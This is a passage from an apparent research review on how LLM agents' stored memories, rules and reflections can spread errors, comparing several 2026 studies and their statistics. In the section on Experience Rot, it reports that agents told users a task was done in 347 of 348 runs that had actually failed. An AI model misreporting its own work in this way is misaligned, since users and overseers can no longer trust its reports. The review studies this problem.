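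*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests how a single planted error spreads through a model's memory. The model kept a running ledger for up to eight steps, at each step reading its own compressed memory and writing the next version. One false subtotal in the first step led to an average of 7.3 wrong steps out of eight on a Llama model and 7.0 on a Claude Sonnet model. Runs without the planted error had no wrong steps. Correcting the subtotal later barely helped, because the compressed memory no longer contained the figures needed to recalculate the rest. When the model kept the original figures, it recovered almost completely, as long as they fit in the space allowed for memory.

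*MemDoctor* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a model that answers questions about earlier conversations and images. Planted false values raised its failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the false record. The increase was 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but 10 points when other records or images did. This fits the contrast between the driver, which had one example, and the medical agent, which had four, though Xiong and colleagues did not vary the number of examples.

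An error can also survive outside the memory, when a wrong answer changes the questions that follow. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traces planted errors in long conversations through this route and through updates to the memory itself. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrong preferences lasted longest, mainly through memory updates. With OLMo3-7B, wrong plans lasted longest, through both routes.

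These studies give stronger evidence of cause than the correlations do. However, the researchers chose the errors, and the memories were conversations or compressed notes, so the studies do not show how often an agent's own mistakes spread through stored episodes.

### Records that seem correct but don't help

A record can pass every check and still be a poor example, a problem Xiong and colleagues call *misaligned experience replay*. In the first version of the paper, the term covers stored tasks that resemble the current one but whose outputs the agent does not end up following. The version published in July 2026 focuses more on the danger of seemingly correct attempts that offer little value as examples or even mislead. This is the whole-episode counterpart of an overgeneralized lesson, since the output was right for its own task but causes problems when the agent retrieves it for another.

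The proposed remedy, *history-based deletion*, judges a record by what happens after the agent uses it. Let $N_i$ be the number of times the agent has retrieved record $i$, and let $\Phi(q_m, e_m)$ be the evaluator's score for the output $e_m$ on the $m$-th task $q_m$ that retrieved it. The agent deletes the record if

$$N_i > n \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{m=1}^{N_i}\Phi(q_m, e_m) \le \beta$$

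The minimum $n$ prevents the agent from deleting a record after one or two unlucky tasks. The medical agent used $n = 5$ and, with the strict evaluator, $\beta = 0.7$. If it retrieved a record for six questions and answered four of them correctly, the record's average would be 0.67, which is below $\beta$, so the agent would delete it.

Whether history-based deletion helped depended on the evaluator, which decided what to store and what to delete. The table shows the resulting change in success rate, in percentage points.

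| Agent | With language-model evaluator | With strict evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | +0.69 | +3.76 |
| Driving | −3.02 | +0.87 |
| Intrusion detection | −7.59 | +4.34 |

With the strict evaluator, all three agents improved, although the driving gain is small and the paper's tables don't report variation between runs. With the language-model evaluator, the intrusion detector's score fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, well below its result with fixed memory. A weak evaluator can cause an agent to store wrong attempts and then to delete good records because the evaluator misjudged the tasks that used them. The intrusion detector ended with 1,115 records, compared with 1,083 without deletion, so the evaluator must have accepted more attempts, although fewer of them were right.

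The gains under the strict evaluator don't prove that the deleted records were harmful. With the strict evaluator, the medical agent answered about 40% of questions correctly, so a record with no effect would average around 0.4, and the agent would delete it after six uses. A good record might also score badly because the agent retrieved it with three poor ones, or because it matched hard questions.

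To support their explanation, Xiong and colleagues compared records that the agent deleted with records that it kept. Inputs in the two groups were about equally similar to those of the new tasks, but the agent's answers resembled the deleted records much less. The researchers suggest that the deleted records gave little guidance and left the agent to rely on its own reasoning. That would make them unhelpful but not necessarily harmful. Proving that a record misleads the agent requires running the same tasks with and without it.

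### How good the evaluator has to be

Real operators seldom have the true answer to every task, because they would then have little use for the agent. The strict evaluator is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what happens in practice. The published version helps fill the gap between the strict and lenient evaluators. According to Ida's summary, it adds an artificial agent that predicts the value of a hidden linear function, and because the researchers know the exact value, they can set how large an error the evaluator lets through.

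A prediction succeeds if its error is at most 1.0. The agent succeeded 67.53% of the time with fixed memory and 70.95% when a strict evaluator stored only attempts within that limit. Loosening the evaluator's limit slightly, to 1.2, lowered the rate to 67.35% and cancelled the benefit of storing new records. The rate fell to 65.78% at a limit of 1.4, 63.18% at 1.6, and 55.48% when every attempt was stored. Only the quality of the evaluator changed between these runs, so they are good causal evidence, though only for a simple numerical task.

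For the other three agents, the published version compares language models as evaluators:

| Policy | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.75% | 40.11% | 71.50% |
| Add everything | 13.05% | 32.32% | 59.90% |
| GPT-4o-mini as evaluator | 26.19% | 36.92% | 74.00% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as evaluator | 32.21% | 40.01% | 68.80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, further trained on 300 judged attempts | 34.66% | 47.37% | 79.50% |
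| Strict evaluator | 38.50% | 51.00% | 85.40% |

The further-trained evaluator beat fixed memory in all three cases. GPT-4.1-mini without that training was no better than fixed memory for driving and worse for intrusion detection. Ida doubts that it is easy to collect 300 judged attempts for each new task, especially where the right answer is hard to define.

Most of the medical and driving figures are within half a point of those in the first version. The exception is the medical agent with GPT-4o-mini as evaluator, which scores 26.19%, compared with 31.35% for the language-model evaluator in the first version. The intrusion agent's figures are far higher than before, except when it stores everything. That policy now lowers its score by more than 11 points, whereas in the first version it barely lowered it. Ida's slides don't explain these changes, and the intrusion results deserve less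 weight than the medical and driving results.

In the published version, history-based deletion with the strict evaluator again helped the medical agent, the driver and the intrusion detector, but it slightly reduced the artificial agent's success rate, from 70.95% to 69.80%. Xiong and colleagues describe the results of later tasks as free quality labels for stored records. These labels take no extra effort only where something already judges the later tasks reliably, and the first version showed how much a poor judge can harm performance.

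### Newer models and tools that change

GPT-4o-mini was already a small model when the experiments began, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving task with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw similar trends. However, in the first version of the paper, these repeats covered only fixed memory and the strict evaluator, with and without deletion, and not the policy of storing everything, which had caused the harm.

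Wang and colleagues found that an agent that retrieves whole trajectories did better than an agent with no memory in all nine combinations of three newer models and three benchmarks. This does not contradict the earlier finding by Xiong and colleagues, who compared a growing memory with a small set of correct examples, which is harder to beat than no memory.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests experience-following more directly on six newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for invitees is "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. The agent first completes a task on one version, and the researchers keep the run only if the result is correct. They then give the agent a similar task on either the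 same version or the other one, without announcing any change. In other runs, the agent does the same final task with no earlier task.

This design avoids the main weakness of the correlations. The final tasks are identical, and the two groups of agents with experience differ only in which version they gained it on. In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, those with experience from the current version succeeded every time, and those with experience from the other version succeeded 23% of the time. In every run with outdated experience, the agent's first attempt used the old meaning.

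The agents in those tests could not look up the right meaning, but copying persisted in tests where they could. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49%. Many agents wrote "attendees" even when the tool description in their input listed "guests". Agents with experience of either kind searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. They also copied details that the task left open, such as the format of a start time, which is hard to explain by the similarity of right answers.

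Xu and colleagues obtained the main results with the earlier task still in the conversation, but the failure also appeared when they moved the experience into memory files, retrieved notes or skills. It got worse as the number of earlier tasks increased. The percentages measure what happens after the researchers deliberately make a silent change, not how often real services change this way. The researchers registered the design and predictions in advance for most of the tests with complete documentation, but not for those with incomplete documentation.

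A strict evaluator would not have prevented these failures. The stored call was correct when the agent made it, so even an evaluator that compared it with the true answer would have stored it. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. An evaluator that relied on the agent's own account, as the medical agent's did, would probably accept the failure as a success and add a second example of the outdated call to the memory.

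Xu and colleagues also tested histories they wrote themselves, as many studies of memory do, instead of the agent's own records. Including a single step that checked the result removed most of the harm from outdated experience, because the agents copied the check along with the call. Studies that use tidy, hand-written histories may therefore underestimate how badly an agent's own records mislead it.

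## Experiments that store distilled rules over many rounds

Wang and colleagues compared stored trajectories with distilled rules by giving the same agents different kinds of memory and letting them practise for ten rounds.

### Rules compared with trajectories

Besides ALFWorld, the agents worked on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent looks for a product that fits a description, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Each agent ran on three open models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B, giving nine combinations of benchmark and model. In every round an agent attempted 50 practice tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks, 134 in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld. All the designs practised on the same tasks, and the researchers repeated the experiment with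 three random seeds.

The table shows success rates after the tenth round, averaged over the three benchmarks. The agent without memory is ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting.

| What the agent stores | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Trajectories | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
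| Rules | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Both | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Rules, with the ExpeL method | 16.7% | 56.0% | 62.2% | 45.0% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

In seven of the nine settings, agents that stored rules did worse than agents that stored the trajectories those rules came from. In the other two, they were ahead by about a point or less. The agents with rules still beat the agent with no memory in all nine, so the paper's title, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, is too strong for this comparison.

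Storing rules alongside trajectories lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate by about 10 points and raised Gemma-4-31B's by more than 2. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, storing both gave the best result of any design, 56.3%, against 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. With Llama on the same benchmark, storing both gave 7.2%, below the 9.4% of the agent without memory. The Llama agent that stored both made barely more than one model call per task, compared with about five when it stored only trajectories, so it seems to have given up almost at once. Wang and colleagues consider this likely but did not establish why it happened.

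### Guidance for one task at a time

Anti-Persistence is the name that Wang and colleagues give to their proposal of discarding each rule after one task. Before a task, the agent retrieves similar trajectories and can have a model write guidance from them. It chooses among four modes:

- *None*: the agent reads the retrieved trajectories as they are.
- *Imitation*: a model extracts reusable patterns of action from successful trajectories.
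- *Strategic*: a model turns successful trajectories into a plan with sub-goals.
- *Corrective*: a model reads failed trajectories, with one success for contrast if there is one, and writes advice on what to avoid.

To choose, the agent consults a log of past tasks that records which mode it used and how the task went. A success counts as 1, less 0.05 if the agent paid for an extra model call to write guidance. The agent looks up as many as ten similar tasks and calculates the average reward $\hat r$ for each mode $\mu$, giving more weight to closer and more recent tasks. It then picks the mode with the highest score:

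$$\mu^{*} = \arg\max_{\mu}\left(\hat r(\mu \mid \tau) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{\max(n_\mu, 1)}}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, $N$ is the number of past tasks consulted, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used mode $\mu$, and $c$ is 0.5. The second term is a bonus for modes that the agent has seldom tried. In an invented example from the paper, two of the ten closest tasks used the corrective mode, with an average reward of 0.65 and a bonus of 0.54, for a score of 1.19. Four used the imitation mode, with an average reward of 0.10 and a smaller bonus of 0.38, for a score of 0.48, so the agent picks the corrective mode.

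The bonus guards against the hot stove effect, since an agent that always chose the mode with the best average might abandon a good mode after two unlucky tasks. For the same reason, the agent cycles through the modes in the first three rounds and later picks one at random on about a tenth of tasks.

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings and beat stored trajectories in all nine, by 6.4 points on average. It used about as many model calls per task (9.3 against 9.5). The size of its advantage is uncertain, however. On WebShop with Qwen3-Coder-Next, Anti-Persistence scored 54.0% with its default parameters, and stored trajectories scored 50.7%. When Wang and colleagues tried eight other values for three of its parameters, such as the number of trajectories it retrieves, it scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, always below stored trajectories. On ALFWorld, the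 same changes also lowered its score, but it still beat stored trajectories. This pattern could come from tuning the parameters on the test tasks or from a lucky run with the default values.

### Keeping the guidance or discarding it

Anti-Persistence also selects modes, so the overall comparison changes several things at once. In a narrower test, Wang and colleagues changed only whether the agent stored its guidance for later tasks.

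| Setting | No memory | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Storing the guidance lowered success in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld it removed the entire benefit of memory, while with Qwen3-Coder-Next it lowered success by only a few points. This is the study's best evidence that storing inferred text is harmful, since the agents wrote the guidance the same way in both conditions.

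However, it does not show that the guidance was false. The model wrote each piece for one task, so it may not help when retrieved for another. For example, advice to go straight to the microwave is sound for heating an egg but useless for finding a book. Rules meant for general use might work better when stored. Stored guidance also takes up room in the input that could have held trajectories.

A smaller experiment tested how the quality of the rules affects an agent's performance. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code. One skill in each pair contained a correct procedure and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, it completed about five more tasks with the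 correct skills and about one fewer with the incorrect ones.

In the other experiment, GPT-5.5 vetted every new rule before an agent on WebShop could store it. This raised the rule-storing agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even rules approved by a strong model can make an agent worse if it has better material to read. Neither experiment includes a measure of variation between runs.

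### Do faulty rules produce new faulty rules?

Error reproduction, in which a faulty rule influences trajectories that are then distilled into more faulty rules, would explain why storing rules does lasting damage. Wang and colleagues looked for it in the logs. They flagged a rule as faulty if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. They then traced each new rule's ancestors, the stored rules that were in the agent's input when it produced the trajectories behind the new rule. In most of the six settings, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

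The result is an association and does not show that errors pass from a parent rule to the rules derived from it. If heating food were the hardest kind of task in ALFWorld, rules about heating would be flagged even if they were all correct, because the agent retrieves them mostly on those tasks. The new rules it draws from the resulting trajectories would also be about heating and would be flagged for the same reason.

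The flags are also unreliable. A rule could be judged once the agent had retrieved it on three test tasks. If the agent succeeds on half of all tasks, a harmless rule retrieved exactly three times gets flagged by chance half the time. The agent also tends to retrieve a child rule that resembles its parent on the same test tasks, so chance may affect both verdicts in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty and shared test tasks could distort the comparison. They do not report how many rules were in each group, and they have not checked the totals against the detailed logs.

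### A method that helps one model and harms another

ExpeL shows most clearly that stored rules can help some models and hurt others, so results from one model don't support a general conclusion about them. On ALFWorld, ExpeL lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3% without memory to 7.2%, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0% and Gemma-4-31B's from 72.7% to 96.7%.

Wang and colleagues do not say why Llama fared so badly. It may write worse rules, or it may follow good rules badly, for instance by applying them rigidly or losing track of the task in a long prompt. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), by Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, provides some support for the second explanation. The researchers had each model write its own guidelines from practice tasks in AppWorld, then gave it some or all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose steadily with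 the number of guidelines, from 79.8% with none to 89.3% with all 191. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% with none to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, but reached 55.4% when it had less to read, with about 29 selected from the same set for each task. The difference between using all 199 and using the selection is about seven tasks out of 168, only slightly more than the five or so that the researchers attribute to noise.

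Whether memory helps depends on the task as well as the model. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, ran ExpeL with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks. It scored 80.3% on average, compared with 79.5% for the same agent without memory. Memory raised the score by about 8 points on ScienceWorld but lowered it by about 5 on the harder tasks of a Minecraft crafting benchmark.

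### Damage from repeated rewriting

Many systems rewrite their rules as new experience arrives. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that such memory tends to help at first and then get worse. On ScienceWorld, the agent's score peaked after about 20 updates and declined until the hundredth, sometimes to below the score without memory. On WebShop, an agent with workflows distilled from 8 trajectories solved 64% of 50 held-out tasks. With workflows from 128 trajectories, it solved 20%, the same as with no memory. An agent that read the raw trajectories continued to perform well as the number of trajectories grew.

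They also ran a test that removed two common causes of bad lessons, a wrong evaluator and poor trajectories. They took 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write a memory. When it wrote the memory from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten passes through the set.

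The fall from 19 to 10 exaggerates the damage, because choosing puzzles that the model has just solved favours lucky successes. The decline was smaller but still substantial on a wider set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least once in ten tries. On these, a single attempt succeeded 58.5% of the time without memory, 55.1% with memory after one pass, and 38.5% after ten.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the update causes the damage by feeding GPT-5.4 the same material in the same order and restricting what it could do at each step.

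| What the model may do when it updates the rules | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing rules | 43.2% |
| Only add rules, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete rules, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add rules, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Store the raw trajectories, with no rules | 76.6% |

Hiding the old rules raised success by 20 points. This is better evidence that old rules damage new ones than the association Wang and colleagues found, because the researchers changed only what the model could see. But it isn't evidence of error reproduction, because the model reads its earlier rules directly while writing new ones.

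The pattern also appeared when stronger models chose how to manage their own memory. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. GLM 5.2 ended at its starting score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below its own. Each peak is the highest of several noisy scores on 50 tasks, so part of the later fall would be expected by chance.

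Distilled memories sometimes work better than raw trajectories. According to *Harness the Memory* (2026), memories that compress experience helped Qwen models most on ALFWorld, where long records distracted the agent from its current surroundings. With a Gemma model, raw records were among the best. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), an agent given a trajectory from a different kind of coding work copied its exact commands and crashed, while one given a general insight succeeded. Lee and colleagues and Jayaram and colleagues both report solid gains from rules, but they built each memory once from a fixed set of attempts. Their results are therefore consistent with the finding that writing a memory once does little harm and rewriting it repeatedly does a lot, although the models and tasks also differ.

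### Variation between runs and the order of tasks

Most published results for self-improving agents come from a single run. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated two established methods several times. Agent Workflow Memory writes short step-by-step procedures from successful attempts and puts all of them into the agent's input. ReasoningBank writes more general insights from successes and failures, and retrieves only the relevant ones. The agents were tested on three benchmarks: WebArena, with 812 tasks on simulated shops, maps, forums and a code-hosting site; VisualWebArena, with 910 tasks that involve images; and SCUBA, with 267 tasks in software for managing customer relations. The main experiments ran each condition three times with GPT-5-mini. The researchers gave the memory writer the true outcome of each attempt, which is more reliable feedback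 than most agents would have in practice.

Results varied widely between runs of the same experiment. On the 180 tasks from the code-hosting site, the best and worst of three runs without memory were 4.4 points apart, a gap that might be mistaken for an improvement in a single-run study. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points. More variation is to be expected when an agent learns as it goes, because an early accident can become a stored lesson that influences everything afterwards.

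The evidence that memory increases variation is weaker than the evidence that variation is large. The standard deviation was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, but estimates from three runs are rough, and both methods share the same baseline. One baseline happened to vary by only 0.3 points, less than the score for a single task, so memory appears to multiply the variation several times. When Ye and colleagues tested ReasoningBank with two other models, it increased variation in 7 of 12 comparisons for one and 5 of 12 for the other.

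Average gains were small. On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 56.3%, compared with 54.8% for the agent without memory, a difference that could easily be chance. After three further runs of each, the scores were 55.6% and 54.2%, and the difference was still not statistically significant. Earlier work with an older model had reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% on most of the same tasks. Ye and colleagues conclude that memory helps an agent less if it already performs well. This may be true, but their results with gpt-oss-120b do not fit it well. That model started at 40.6%, 14 points below GPT-5-mini, and did not improve with ReasoningBank.

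The order of tasks made more difference. In WebArena's default order, the success rate without memory starts at around 75% in some parts of the benchmark and later falls below 40%, so the agent practises on easy tasks before it reaches hard ones. Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two ways.

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Memory, default order | Memory, two shuffled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
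| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1%, 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8%, 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4%, 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0%, 56.4% |

On WebArena, shuffling the order turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points into a loss of about 4.5. On VisualWebArena, the same method did slightly better in shuffled order. The WebArena result also held for gpt-oss-120b and, by a single point, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

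Starting with easy tasks could help because it fills the memory with successes before the agent has to rely on it, as in the earlier worked example where better records lead to more success. But shuffling also separates similar tasks that were next to each other, which may leave the agent without lessons when they would be most useful. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, people who use an agent at work won't send it requests in order of difficulty.

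### Wrong lessons that the researchers found

Ye and colleagues then read some of the memories ReasoningBank had produced. Many contained advice to use a website's API, the interface through which programs exchange data with it. The agent could only click and type in a browser, but the memory writer had not been given this information. Other lessons were to ask the user for confirmation. This is sensible in general, but the test had no user to reply, so an agent that followed the advice could wait until its time ran out.

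Some lessons came from misunderstood tasks. One request in WebArena reads, in effect, "I grind my teeth, show me something that could help", and the agent is supposed to find a mouth guard in the online shop. The agent gave medical advice instead and failed. It then stored the lesson that one should gather details about the patient before offering medical guidance, which is good advice for a clinician but has nothing to do with the failure.

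In another case, the agent correctly reported that a user had spent $0.00 in a shop one day. Because of a bug, the benchmark's checking program accepted only "0" and marked the answer wrong. The agent concluded that it should have looked for purchases under other accounts. This was a reasonable response to a false verdict, but it could send the agent on a pointless search the next time a user has spent nothing.

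In the most revealing case, the map site failed to load a route, so the agent took the coordinates of an airport and a university from the page address and calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, which gives distances on a sphere. It added 30% for bends in the road and estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes. The question was whether the trip took less than an hour, so the answer "yes" passed, and the agent stored the method as a reliable fallback. The earlier it stored this lesson, the more often it used it on later map tasks. The method is defensible as an emergency measure, but it gives the wrong answer whenever someone needs the actual route or distance. Chance determined whether the agent picked up this habit in a given run, which may help explain why runs diverged.

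The researchers examined only part of the memory and chose cases as illustrations. They counted how often the agent retrieved lessons that mentioned APIs or the haversine formula, but did not remove those lessons to see whether the success rate recovered. Their evidence shows that the agents stored and used wrong lessons, but not how many points the agents lost because of them.

### Telling the memory writer more

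Ye and colleagues suspected that the memory writer made these mistakes because it knew too little about the tasks and the environment. They gave it the scoring criteria for each task, a record of which clicks and entries had failed, and instructions not to recommend APIs, outside websites or user confirmation. The agent itself never saw the criteria.

Each addition helped a little. Together they raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other, and left it about the same in the default order. Ye and colleagues calculate that the additions recovered 31% of the lost performance. Their averages imply a recovery closer to 44% when measured against the agent without memory. The agent with memory still did worse than the agent without it in both shuffled orders, and the researchers do not know why.

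The improvement is some evidence that missing information caused part of the harm. But the scoring criteria can contain parts of the right answer, such as the names of the products the agent should have found, and an operator would seldom have that information.

### Why a long run seldom identifies the lesson at fault

The overall success rate in a long run measures only the net effect of memory, so a method that helps on many tasks and hurts on many others can have the same average as one that does nothing. Lee and colleagues measure the two effects separately. *Gain* is how often the agent with memory solves a task that it usually fails without memory, and *regression* is how often it fails a task that it usually solves without memory.

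Even a failure on a task that an agent used to solve is weak evidence of a bad lesson in its memory. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it had usually solved. Agents using ExpeL or either of two other existing methods failed about as many or more, so much of their regression would probably have occurred without any memory. Jayaram and colleagues found that about 32 of 168 tasks switched between success and failure across identical runs, although the total number solved hardly changed.

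The agent also reads several lessons at once, and the task produces a single result for all of them. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) scores each memory by the success of the tasks that retrieved it, but acknowledges that these scores can't isolate each memory's contribution. Over many rounds, the lessons also change what the agent stores next, so a mistake in the first round may cause harm in the eighth through other records it influenced.

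Lee and colleagues tried to identify why runs failed by having a language model compare failed runs that used memory with successful runs of the same tasks without it. They gave the model 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved all three times without memory. The model attributed 184 of them, or 52%, to something the agent had read in memory. In 70 cases the lesson was wrong, in 41 it was valid but did not apply, in 45 the agent misused a sound lesson, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. The model found no link to memory in the other 171. These counts come from one model's reading of the logs, not from tests of the lessons.

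## Tests and inspections of single lessons

Lee and colleagues had a language model read the logs and judge which lessons had caused failures. Researchers can study a lesson more reliably by comparing it with a known fact about the task to see whether it is true, or by running the same tasks with and without it to see its effect. Both checks are useful because whether a lesson is true does not determine whether it does harm.

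### False diagnoses in Reflexion's logs

Dixit and colleagues made the first kind of check on Reflexion, whose agent writes a diagnosis after each failure and reads it when it tries the same task again. They use *memory confabulation* to mean a false account of the task that the agent stores and keeps acting on, even though the environment presents the correct task at every reset. The term comes from psychology, where confabulation means mistaking something the mind produced for something it observed. Unlike a hallucination, which is usually one wrong output, a confabulated memory goes back into the model's input on later attempts.

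To detect false diagnoses without relying on anyone's judgement, the researchers used the file names of ALFWorld tasks, which contain the object the agent has to handle. A reflection $r_t$, written after trial $t$ of task $\tau$, counts as confabulated if it doesn't mention that object:

$$\operatorname{obj}(\tau) \notin r_t$$

This test is crude. A reflection can name the mug and still be wrong about which step caused the failure, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. A reflection that contains only the advice to look on the other desk would fail the test even if the advice were right.

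A second measure, the *Reflection Repetition Rate* (RRR), detects an agent that keeps storing the same diagnosis:

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{\text{reflections that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections} - 1}$$

Two reflections are near copies if a text-matching program gives them a similarity of at least 0.85 out of 1. If an agent writes nine reflections and five of them nearly copy earlier ones, the RRR is 5/8, or 0.63, because the first reflection has no earlier one to copy. The researchers call a memory *frozen* when the rate is 0.5 or higher. A high RRR doesn't show that the reflections are false, since an agent might repeat a correct diagnosis that it fails to act on.

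They applied both measures to Reflexion's public logs, in which GPT-3.5-turbo had up to 15 trials at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. The agent wrote at least one reflection for 50 of the tasks, and its memory was frozen for 16 of them. Those 16 memories contained 121 reflections, and none mentioned the correct object. On one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

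A count of exactly zero is surprising. If the logs and the task files were numbered differently, sound reflections on one task would look like inventions about another, and the paper describes no check for this. The paper's results table is also doubtful. It lists 12 of the 16 tasks as solved in two to nine trials, although an agent looking for the wrong object should rarely succeed. The same table contradicts this by counting none of the 16 as solved within ten trials.

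Tasks with frozen memories took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the RRR correlated strongly with the number of trials (0.81). Part of this link is automatic, because an agent that fails more often writes more reflections and has more chances to repeat itself. Dixit and colleagues also note that the tasks with frozen memories may be harder.

They found frozen memories on 55 of 67 WebShop tasks and on 4 of 23 HumanEval problems. They attribute the difference to feedback, since WebShop gives only an overall result, whereas HumanEval's unit tests show the agent which check its program failed. In WebShop, 56% of the frozen reflections described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which size, colour or price requirement the agent had missed. The explanation is plausible and fits Reflexion's finding that reflection did not help without tests,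 but the benchmarks differ in many other ways. The paper also reports a 46% frozen rate for HotpotQA, but this is the share of questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven trials, so it doesn't measure repetition.

### Running the task without the reflections

To test whether the reflections caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each trial. The agent solved two tasks, each in one trial. In the logs, the same two tasks had taken seven and eight trials with memory. The researchers present this as causal evidence that the stored reflections were harmful.

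The evidence is weaker than it seems, because Reflexion's agent also has no reflections on its first trial. Memory therefore cannot explain why the agent failed on first trials in the logs but succeeded on them in the rerun, although chance or a change in the model could. The reflections may still have hurt the agent's performance on later trials. To show this, the researchers would need to know how often the agent succeeds on a fresh attempt, and one success on each of two tasks is not enough to estimate that.

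The agent failed the other 14 tasks in all ten trials without memory, and Dixit and colleagues conclude that these tasks were beyond its ability. But if the trial counts in the results table are correct, the agent had solved ten of the 14 within nine trials when it had its reflections, so the reflections may have helped on more tasks than they harmed.

### Giving the agent evidence for its diagnosis

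One remedy that researchers tried, *grounded reflection*, requires the agent to quote the step that failed, give the cause in one sentence, and then write a plan that names exact objects. In another, *programmatic feedback extraction*, a program finds actions that had no effect or that the agent repeated in a loop, and adds them to the reflection prompt along with the task description.

With programmatic extraction, 134 of 156 reflections mentioned the correct object, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The improvement in object mentions is partly due to the prompt, which states the task and asks for the exact objects. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, only one more than with no memory or with grounded reflection. The extra task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. After reading that its earlier action had done nothing, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded on its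 fourth trial.

On the four HumanEval problems with frozen memories, the agent solved two with the remedy and two without it. The remedy doesn't explain the one new success, because the agent solved that problem on its first attempt, before writing any reflection. With the remedy, the agent also failed a problem that it had solved without the remedy.

A reflection can name the right object and still not help. GPT-4o-mini named the correct object in all 142 of its ordinary reflections but solved only two of the 16 tasks with them. On one task, it wrote its reflections as numbered plans and then submitted text from the plans as actions for nine trials in a row.

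Dixit and colleagues argue that ExpeL has the same weakness, and that a false rule becomes established once it receives two votes. They did not test this, although ExpeL lost its gain on HotpotQA when its rule-writer also read Reflexion's diagnoses.

### One lesson, four groups of tasks

A lesson can be true and still do harm where it doesn't apply. *When Should Agents Remember?* opens with a diagnostic study that tests for this by adding one lesson to an agent's memory and running a range of tasks with and without it.

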